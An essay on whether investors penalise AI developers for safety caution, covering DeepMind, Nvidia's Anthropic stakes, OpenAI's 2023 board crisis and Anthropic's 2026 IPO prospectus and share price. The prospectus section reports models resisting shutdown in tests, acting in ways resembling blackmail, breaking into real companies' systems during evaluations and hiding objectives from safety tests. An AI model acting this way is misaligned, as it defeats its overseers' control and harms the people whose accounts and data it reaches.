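In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a small London company with almost nothing to sell. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had said in a 2011 LessWrong interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", and Google could easily have found the interview before making an offer.

Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind but didn't announce a price. eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK's DeepMind* (2014) put the price at about $400 million in cash, while other reports at the time gave figures as high as $650 million. eWeek also cited a report that Google had beaten Facebook in a bidding war.

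The news site The Information reported that month that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board. Hassabis later confirmed in interviews that the deal provided for one and barred military use of DeepMind's technology. The evidence about Facebook's offer is closer to hearsay. Some journalists later wrote that Facebook would have paid more but wouldn't accept the ethics board, but neither Google nor Facebook has published the terms it offered.

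If those accounts are right, the founders paid for the caution themselves by turning down a higher offer from Facebook. Facebook would have lost the deal over safety conditions that Google accepted.

The conditions also turned out to require little of Google. They were easy to accept in 2014, when DeepMind's technology earned almost nothing. Google never published the ethics board's membership, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that it had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

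### Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company gave up more than DeepMind did. He said Safe Superintelligence would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its backers agreed to wait indefinitely for revenue. They still invested $2 billion in April 2025, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*. Most of them were probably hoping for an enormous eventual payoff rather than paying for caution itself.

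Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence outright that year and separately tried to recruit Sutskever, who rejected both offers. *Meta tried to buy Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025) summarizes the reports, which came from unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC.

In July 2025 Sutskever announced that Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, had left, and Gross joined Meta's new AI laboratory (SiliconANGLE, *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta's new AI lab*, 2025). In the announcement, Sutskever also mentioned rumors that companies wanted to buy Safe Superintelligence and said he was flattered, but he named no bidder or price. Without a price, nobody can tell whether Meta offered more or less because of the company's focus on safety.

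The bid suggests that Zuckerberg, who thought existential risk remote, would have bought a company founded on the opposite assumption, though he may only have wanted its researchers. An acquirer who dislikes a company's caution can end it after the sale, unless the sellers have written it into the contract, as DeepMind's founders did. Investors who buy a minority stake can't do that, so their behavior is better evidence of how much caution they will tolerate.

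### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei said about AI. Nvidia still agreed on 18 November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, alongside up to $5 billion from Microsoft. heise online's *Microsoft, Nvidia, and Anthropic* reported that the deal almost doubled Anthropic's valuation, so Nvidia doesn't seem to have demanded a low price in return for tolerating Amodei's warnings.

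Huang was much friendlier that day. In a video about the deal, he praised Anthropic's "seminal work in AI safety" and Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). He was announcing a $10 billion investment in the company, so he had little choice but to praise it.

Huang went back to disagreeing with Amodei in 2026. At a Salesforce conference in September, speaking on the same stage Amodei had used earlier, he told the industry to run as fast as it could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). At a White House lunch on 29 September, he and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. This account comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the lunch (cited in Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang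 questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

Less than eight weeks later, Nvidia bought more of Anthropic. It was one of seven companies that together paid $26 billion for shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google paid about $10 billion of that, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $12.5 billion for Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners. All seven accepted shares with no vote on general matters, so the shares gave them no say in how cautious Anthropic would be.

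The second purchase is weaker evidence about Huang personally, because someone else may have approved the final terms. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board had removed him that month and reinstated him only on 23 November, days after its chair had said the board did not intend to.

Nvidia could also earn its money back from chip sales. Under the 2025 deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia hardware, and to further capacity of up to one gigawatt. If the deal brought Nvidia $15 billion of extra chip sales, and Nvidia kept 70 cents of each dollar after manufacturing costs, it would earn $10.5 billion. That is slightly more than its maximum investment, even if its Anthropic shares became worthless. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway.

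Nvidia invested in Anthropic even though Amodei's politics could cost it money. Amodei has pushed for stricter bans on selling advanced chips to China, where Huang wants to keep selling them. He also argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are prone to misuse. Olson (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* that Nvidia could sell a lot of chips if such models produced many rivals to Anthropic. Nvidia's managers presumably decided that Anthropic would lobby for these policies whether or not Nvidia owned part of it, so refusing to invest would have lost Nvidia a customer without changing policy in Washington.

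### OpenAI's investors in November 2023

OpenAI's backers had no vote when its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The board was that of a non-profit, which controlled the company, and it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission. The company had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

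Reuters reported that some backers were also looking into suing the directors, but no investor sued before Altman came back. Microsoft increased the pressure on 20 November, when Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI laboratory there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

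The employees also had a financial reason to want what the investors wanted. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees probably also liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributed the reversal to the employees' revolt and "huge pressure from investors". The share sale closed in February 2024, at a valuation that *The New York Times* put at $80 billion or more. The crisis seems to have cost the sellers little once he was back.

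The board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, although people often retell the episode as investors defeating a cautious board. Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

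Safety played some part in Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If that is accurate, they were willing to sacrifice the investors' money for the mission, even though no AI danger had prompted the dismissal.

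The investors had begun pressing for Altman's return before the board chose Shear, so their campaign can't have been a reaction to Shear's public support for slowing AI development sharply. Altman had also signed the extinction statement six months earlier, which made him an unlikely choice for investors who wanted to hear no warnings. The investors wanted the man who had made OpenAI valuable, and would probably have fought for him even if he had been gloomier about AI.

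### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is a clearer case of caution that cost money, though the caution concerned how people would use Claude more than whether AI would escape control. The Defense Department had agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million. Even if paid in a single year, that would have been only about 1.4% of the company's run-rate revenue the following February.

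Anthropic lost the work because it would not drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump's order to federal agencies that February then put Anthropic's other government sales at risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterward.

The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials had mostly used such measures against suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and the label can stop defense contractors from using a product in their military work. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, some of which also sell to the Pentagon, so the label threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reported.

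Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The August ruling makes it harder to separate what a company says from what it does. If the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, some of the damage came from its public statements as well as its refusal. But a company can provoke officials by publicly criticizing their contract terms, without mentioning extinction, so the ruling doesn't show that Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe caused the trouble.

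Investors kept buying throughout the dispute. Anthropic had announced its $30 billion round about two weeks before Trump's order, so that round is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the dispute. The next round is better evidence because investors put in $65 billion in May, at more than twice the valuation, while the dispute was still unresolved.

Sales explain much of investors' confidence. Run-rate revenue more than tripled between the two rounds, and Rolfes reported that the number of customers paying more than $1 million a year had grown from roughly 500 to more than 1,000 in about two months. Some buyers may have stayed away because of the Pentagon, but investors would have had trouble noticing their absence in these figures.

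Anthropic's revenue multiple fell between the two rounds. The dispute could have contributed, but the multiple had already been falling as Anthropic grew. The two causes can't be separated without a similar developer that accepted the Pentagon's terms and grew at the same speed. OpenAI accepted terms of its own, but it grew much more slowly.

So investors tolerated a refusal that turned out to cost Anthropic little. They might react differently if the company turned down a fifth of its revenue, or refused a customer in a year when sales were flat.

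### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Olson thought the dispute should make Anthropic's founders reconsider their approach to Washington. Trump had called the company's bosses "leftwing nut jobs" but had personally invited Huang back to Nvidia. Anthropic's shares fell on the news of Huang's return, while other technology stocks rose. Olson wrote that Anthropic now had a duty to its shareholders, so "perhaps their principled approach to the Washington bear pit will need softening". The fall is weak evidence for her argument, because she also noted that Huang's return might help the open-weight models that compete with Claude, which could also explain the fall.

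Anthropic's duty to its shareholders is also looser than most companies' because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its prospectus, its directors have to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who held back a profitable model could cite the last two as reasons.

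The law allows such a decision but does little to require it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so a member of the public who feared a dangerous release could not use the law to stop it. A board that wanted to hurry could also argue that falling behind less careful rivals would harm humanity.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the board take the purpose seriously. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described it as an independent check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. A special class of stock lets them elect four of the seven directors.

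The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, enough to fill the other three seats. Before the IPO, private investors holding voting preferred shares had elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Public shareholders paid $81 billion for their shares but can't elect a director unless the founders agree, so they can't make the board more or less cautious on their own.

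Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the Trust, despite its four seats, if the employees joined them, and that it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The employees hold a separate class of stock that votes on limited matters. Many also own ordinary shares, so they might turn against the Trust if it made a decision that threatened the share price, much as OpenAI's employees turned against their board.

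Suppliers could apply pressure too, although their shares carry no general vote. Zinner noted that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He added that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire the staff mattered more than a board seat would have.

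### The discount argument

The argument for a discount is that shareholders should pay less for a company whose board may legally put other goals ahead of their returns. Axios thought this was most likely to matter if Anthropic's public benefit status drew attention again, as it arguably had during the Pentagon dispute.

If investors see a 10% chance that Anthropic's board will one day hold back a product and thereby cut the company's value by a fifth, the fair discount is 2%, or about $30 billion at the IPO valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Investors should subtract any losses that the delay would prevent. If releasing the product carried a serious risk of an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic, a board able to block the release might be worth a premium.

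OpenAI's experience gives investors reasons both to raise and to lower the discount. A board with a duty to a mission dismissed a successful chief executive without consulting the company's backers, so the danger to investors is real. But the board lost within a week, which suggests that directors can't easily impose a large loss on people who can leave or withhold money.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the discount. Rolfes came closest in June, though he did not convert governance points into dollars. He expected the full prospectus to move Anthropic's governance score from 8.0 to between 5.5 and 8.5. A score of 5.5 would have lowered the company's overall score by half a point.

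In his figures, a company's valuation divided by its overall quality score out of ten mostly shows how big the company is. Investors valued Anthropic at $117.7 billion per point, about a third less than OpenAI's $177.5 billion, which looks like a discount. But they valued Databricks, which has no mission to prevent catastrophe and scored highest of all, at only $15.1 billion per point.

A comparison with OpenAI couldn't isolate the effect of public benefit status, because OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, controlled by a non-profit foundation. Smaller companies are poor comparisons too. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic would be the most valuable company ever to have the status. When Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, asked its shareholders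 to approve a conversion in 2021, about 99% of the votes cast were in favor. The shareholders evidently didn't expect to lose much, but nobody thought Veeva might have to stop selling its main product to protect humanity.

Founder control, which Rolfes would also have counted against the company, makes measurement even harder. Anthropic's founders received their 50.1% at the same IPO that first gave the company a public share price, so any discount in that price could reflect the founders' votes, the Trust's directors or the legal purpose. Comparing Anthropic's voting and non-voting shares wouldn't separate these causes, because the same board makes the safety decisions that affect both.

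The best opportunity to measure what investors think the Trust could cost them would come if it used its power against management for the first time, for instance by replacing directors who wanted to release a model. Any fall in Anthropic's shares relative to its competitors' would give a rough estimate, though it would be too high if the dispute also revealed that the model was dangerous.

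## Risk warnings in public filings and the Anthropic IPO

A company that sells shares to the public must describe what could make them lose value. Amodei therefore had less choice about discussing catastrophe in the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 than he has in an essay or interview. Companies run by optimists must follow the same rule, so a filing reveals less than a speech about what a leader believes. But everyone who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO could read the warning before buying them.

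### What the law requires

The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares "speculative or risky" and to explain how each one affects the business. It discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Human extinction would be so great a harm that even a small probability might make it material. But it would also destroy every other investment, so a lawyer could argue that a reasonable investor would ignore it when choosing between shares. A lesser catastrophe that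 ruined only the developer responsible would be material under either argument.

Companies rarely need to settle the question, because they can easily add a sentence and could be liable for large damages if they leave it out. IPO buyers who sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses up to the offer price, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum liability is the $81.3 billion it raised. Buyers who already knew the missing fact can't recover anything, which gives a company a good reason to warn them prominently.

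Speeches carry less legal risk than filings. An executive has no general duty to bring up catastrophe, and shareholders who sue over a misleading speech usually have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. That would be hard to show when the claim is about the odds of something that has never happened. Huang can tell a television interviewer that the chance of the world ending in 2030 is zero, but Nvidia's lawyers would probably not let him put that in a filing.

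Amodei's earlier warnings also left Anthropic with less choice about what to disclose. If the prospectus had omitted catastrophe risk and an accident had then caused the shares to fall, buyers' lawyers could have quoted those warnings against the company. They would have less such evidence against a company whose leader had always been reassuring. Investors who treated the prospectus as independent confirmation of Amodei's views would therefore partly be counting the same warning twice.

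Companies also get into legal trouble for describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet's 2018 filings reported no material change in its risks after the company had found a flaw that exposed users' data on Google+, its social network. A federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Cases like this give a developer whose models have already misbehaved a strong reason to disclose those incidents.

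### What other companies disclose

Before Anthropic's prospectus, the best evidence on what companies tell shareholders about AI came from their annual reports. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed for 2020 to 2024. They found about 110,000 matches for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked a random 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

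The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in the 2020 reports to 43% in the 2024 reports. About a quarter of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse. The SEC had been punishing companies for exaggerating their use of AI, which may have made companies more cautious about promoting their use of AI than about warning of its risks.

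To find out which risks companies were describing, the researchers also read the AI passages in 50 companies' reports for 2024. They picked the ten largest US technology firms, 20 randomly chosen companies, and 20 that had just started to mention AI as a risk. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences by type of risk and settled their disagreements. The technology firms devoted an average of 17 sentences to legal risks, 11 to competition, 8 to harms to society and 2 to reputation, with some sentences counted under more than one heading.

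The harms to society were mostly cyberattacks, fraud and leaks of private data. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, a category that includes an AI system's ability to help make weapons or manipulate people. The technology firms included Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders dismissed talk of catastrophe, and Tesla, whose chief executive, Musk, had warned about it for years. Tesla doesn't mainly sell AI models, so its lawyers had less reason to raise the subject than Anthropic's did. Still, Musk's warnings apparently didn't affect Tesla's filing, which left out dangerous capabilities just as Meta's did.

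The wording was often vague. Meta told shareholders that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and that it might lack control over what third parties did with the technology. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noted that large technology companies tended to attribute AI's harms to outsiders in this way and rarely mentioned their own part in creating the systems. Alphabet had warned in its report for 2018 that AI products could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Microsoft was somewhat franker, telling shareholders that poor practices, its own or other companies', could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", but this wording covers both minor harms and catastrophe.

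These reports predate the 2026 incidents in which several developers' models broke into outside systems, so newer filings may be more explicit. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the risk factors of SpaceX, which owns xAI, took up 38 pages of a prospectus of more than 250. Anthropic's took up 93 pages out of 335. Musk and Amodei have given similar odds of disaster, so something else must explain most of the difference in length.

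### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Reading them at a normal speed would take more than four and a half hours. Meta filed in 2012, as Facebook, when prospectuses were generally shorter. The second-longest risk section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a threat to human survival. Much of Anthropic's section covered ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, opposition to data centers, and reliance on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft.

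The best-known sentence is 61 of the 69,800 words. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if its developers and operators didn't take appropriate precautions. It thought the danger was greatest if people misused, copied or weaponized the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

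Amodei gives his own odds of disaster in interviews, but in the filing Anthropic gave no odds and attributed the concerns to unnamed people, including some of its own staff. The condition about precautions weakens the sentence further, because someone certain that every developer would take adequate precautions could accept the whole sentence and still put the chance of extinction at zero. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

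Other passages are less famous but more alarming, because they concern Anthropic's own operations. The company admitted that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in one model could therefore spread to its successors and compound. Anthropic added that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterward. Nolan reported that the company also said its models had become better at hiding their objectives from safety tests, which might make it harder to measure whether they do what people intend.

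Anthropic also reported past incidents. In tests, its models had tried to resist being shut down and had behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". Four models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take over an administrator's account, then collected more passwords, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

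The passage on insurance has the clearest connection to the share price. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic accident could cause more damage than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. For example, if an accident cost $100 billion and insurers paid $5 billion, Anthropic could owe the remaining $95 billion, and its shareholders would lose about 6% of the company's value at the IPO price. In a much larger accident, limited liability would cap their loss at the value of their shares.

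Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Investors could learn from both warnings that Anthropic could lose money by doing too little or too much about safety, but not which mistake its managers were more likely to make.

The founders presented the same dangers as a reason to invest. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". In a post quoted by Direct Message News, the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused AI leaders of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Investors who agreed with him could read much of the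 prospectus as a promise of faster growth.

The most specific warning came a week later. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Reaching it would trigger extra safety rules, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike a general statement about advanced AI, this warning will soon prove right or wrong. But Anthropic also disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and computing and other commitments of about $895 billion in the same amendment, so any change in investors' views that day could have had several causes.

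### The sale

Anthropic hadn't yet proposed a price when it filed the amendment. It later planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58–64 billion. On 18 November, it set the final price at $83, above that range, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*. It also increased the number of shares to 980 million, raising $81.3 billion.

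A company can seldom raise both the price and the number of shares unless investors have ordered far more than it planned to sell. Such demand doesn't mean investors liked the warnings, which had been public for weeks and were known when the bankers chose the $70–78 range. The increase from $78 to $83 reflects what the bankers learned afterward from investors' orders.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that they fell close to $97 within about half an hour. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price.

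The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and US share indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Relative to the market, Anthropic's shares therefore did slightly better than 17%. The next morning they were down about 6% before trading opened, which would have put them near $91, still roughly 10% above the offer price. The risk factors hadn't changed overnight, so they don't explain the fall. The market sell-off and investors' second thoughts about the price are more likely causes.

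### What the first-day rise measures

The first-day return is the closing price divided by the offer price, minus one. Both prices were set after the warnings were published, so if the warnings affected how much investors would pay, they should have affected both prices.

If the prospectus had made every investor willing to pay 10% less than they would have paid for an otherwise identical company with an optimistic chief executive, the warnings would have reduced Anthropic's value by 10% without changing its first-day return. Without the warnings, the bankers would have set the offer price at about $92 and the shares would have closed at about $108, which is also a rise of 17%.

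The rise shows that buyers wanted more shares than they could get at $83. Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price. Someone who thought the warnings made the shares worth only $60 could refuse to buy, but betting against them would have been difficult, because that normally requires borrowing shares to sell, and few are available to borrow on the first day.

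Individual investors may have added to the demand. Anthropic considered reserving 15–20% of the offering for them, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026), which cited Bloomberg. At the final size, that would have been $12–16 billion of shares. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes said individuals' money is "less sensitive to price", so relying on it lets banks charge more than institutions alone would pay. Individuals are also probably less likely than institutions to read the risk factors, which run to 69,800 words.

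The rise wasn't unusual either. Jay Ritter's records of American IPOs since 1980 show an average first-day return of about 19%. First-day returns on very large offerings have varied a lot, even among companies that hadn't warned investors that their products might wipe out humanity. Facebook closed less than 1% above its offer price in 2012, and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba closed 38% above in 2014.

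A high first-day return benefits the buyers who received shares at the offer price, not the seller. Each share that Anthropic sold for $83 was worth $97.17 by the evening, so the sellers gave up about $13.9 billion on paper. If investors had wanted to reward Anthropic for candor, they could have paid a higher offer price, which would have made the first-day rise smaller.

### Research on prospectus language

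Economists have tested how the wording of a prospectus affects the price, but not yet with a company that warned of human extinction. *IPO First-Day Returns, Offer Price Revisions, Volatility, and Form S-1 Language* (Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, 2013) examines 1,887 American IPOs between 1997 and 2010, counting words that express uncertainty, such as "may" and "could". Companies that used more of these words tended to have larger first-day rises, bigger changes between the proposed and final prices, and more volatile shares afterward.

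A large first-day gain is usually explained as a cost to the company rather than a reward for admitting doubt. If a prospectus leaves investors unsure what a company is worth, they will buy only if the shares are cheap, and cheap shares then jump when trading starts. Suppose two companies' shares both end the first day at $100. The company with the clear prospectus sold its shares at $90, and the one with the vague prospectus sold them at $80. The second company's shares rose 25% and the first company's only 11%, but the second company raised $10 less per share.

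If Anthropic's wording contributed to its 17% rise, it probably did so by lowering the offer price. The wording may have had no effect, since the rise was slightly below average. Word counts also can't isolate catastrophe risk, because "could pose existential risks" scores the same as "could lose key employees". Investors valuing Anthropic in November faced many other uncertainties, including $895 billion of commitments.

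Specific disclosure may help a company that is going public. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg separated the standard text in each prospectus, which also appears in similar or recent ones, from the text specific to the company. Companies with more specific text tended to have more accurate offer prices and smaller first-day price rises. In a 2012 paper, they argued that companies use both disclosure and a low offer price as protection against lawsuits. A low price leaves fewer buyers with losses to sue over, and a full warning weakens the case of those who do lose money. A company that discloses more therefore has less need to underprice its shares.

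The best reason to think that a candid prospectus raises the price is probably its legal benefit, more than how investors feel about the message. But Hanley and Hoberg's results imply that candor should make the first-day rise smaller, so commentators who cite Anthropic's rise as a reward for honesty have the direction wrong. A company whose chief executive dismisses catastrophe on television can also get the legal benefit by having careful lawyers write its prospectus.

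### Whether the warnings told buyers anything new

Some readers dismissed the warnings as boilerplate, the standard text that lawyers put in every filing. Ritter noted that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). Mowshowitz thought most such prospectuses were repetitive boilerplate but said the parts that matter are still worth reading.

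An investor might believe that one AI developer in ten is reckless enough to cause a disaster, and expect lawyers for careful and reckless developers alike to include the same sentence about existential risk. When she finds that sentence in Anthropic's prospectus, she should still put the chance that Anthropic is reckless at one in ten. The sentence would be informative only if one group were more likely than the other to include it.

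Even boilerplate can be informative. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that share prices reflected the disclosures. They studied annual reports of companies whose shares were already trading, so investors could compare each year's text with the previous year's. Investors couldn't do that with Anthropic, which had never published a prospectus before.

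Much of what Anthropic disclosed about catastrophe risk was already public by October. Investors knew Amodei's estimate of the odds, and the company had announced the four break-ins over the summer. The new material was mainly about how those dangers might affect the business, such as the limits of insurance and the admission that AI might soon speed up the company's research. These passages were the most likely to change an investor's estimate of the company's value, but they could have raised or lowered it, because faster research means more capable products sooner and a greater chance of an accident.

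The effect of the risk warnings on Anthropic's valuation is hard to measure because its shares didn't trade publicly until 24 days after the prospectus came out. People did bet on the company's value in prediction markets, which Mowshowitz reported fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. A similar change might be visible after the risk factors appeared, but Anthropic published them together with its detailed accounts, so it would be hard to tell which one bettors were responding to.

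If OpenAI goes ahead with an IPO, its prospectus would make a useful comparison. The two companies build similar models and would file under the same disclosure rules, and their lawyers can read each other's filings. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's sentence about existential risk, that would be evidence that the sentence is boilerplate. If OpenAI left it out, investors would have a rare chance to compare two similar companies that gave different warnings, though the companies would also differ in revenue, ownership and timing.

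*Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that three House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on 27 October. They asked for every known case in which a model escaped control or got around its safeguards. They also asked to be told of new cases within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. A count of such incidents at each developer would tell investors more than a generic risk warning that all five companies could use.

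### Warren's objection

On the same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Amodei four pages of questions about the prospectus. She asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology would not become an existential threat, whether its safety controls matched its models' abilities, and how going public would affect the danger. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic couldn't cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment in the company. She wrote that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital ...", and asked for answers by 3 November.

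The day before trading began, she complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to Americans' retirement savings. Her objection was not that the company had hidden the danger, since she quoted its own warning against it. A professional investor can read the prospectus and decide not to buy, but a written warning gives little protection to people whose pension funds buy the shares, because they usually don't make that choice themselves.

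*The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) went further, but its concerns were mainly financial. Scherer cited nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, the unaudited 2026 results, and circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers. Sacks, who disagrees with Warren about most AI policy, had also said in September that the IPO "must be paused" until someone investigated the claims of the researcher who had resigned.

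US securities law generally lets a company sell a very risky investment as long as it describes the risks honestly, so the SEC was never likely to stop the sale over the dangers of AI. Anthropic's prospectus, like others, has a notice on its cover stating that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. At the end of October, 杨 found no public sign that Warren's letter had changed the timetable, and three weeks later Anthropic raised more money than it had planned.

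Warren's letter could still have put off some buyers. If it persuaded a few cautious pension funds to stay out, other investors bought the shares those funds would have bought, and the offer price might have been a dollar or two higher without the letter. Her warnings about regulation and retirement savings also reached investors at the same time as the company's warnings about risks to humanity, which makes it harder to measure the effect of either.

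Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The existing one couldn't easily serve that purpose, because its legal subject is what shareholders might lose and securities law doesn't require the company to estimate harm to anyone else.

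## Share prices after calls to slow down

The effect of Anthropic's prospectus on its share price is hard to isolate. Speeches and essays are easier to study because the date, and often the hour, of their release is known. Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, 30 November and 6 December 2026. Chipmakers' shares fell heavily after the first call. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the second and fell more than 8% the day after the third.

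Investors had other news to react to on all three days, so these raw price changes don't show what they thought of Amodei's calls.

### How an event study works

To estimate the effect of a piece of news, economists compare a share's return that day with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

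β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and it is normally close to zero.

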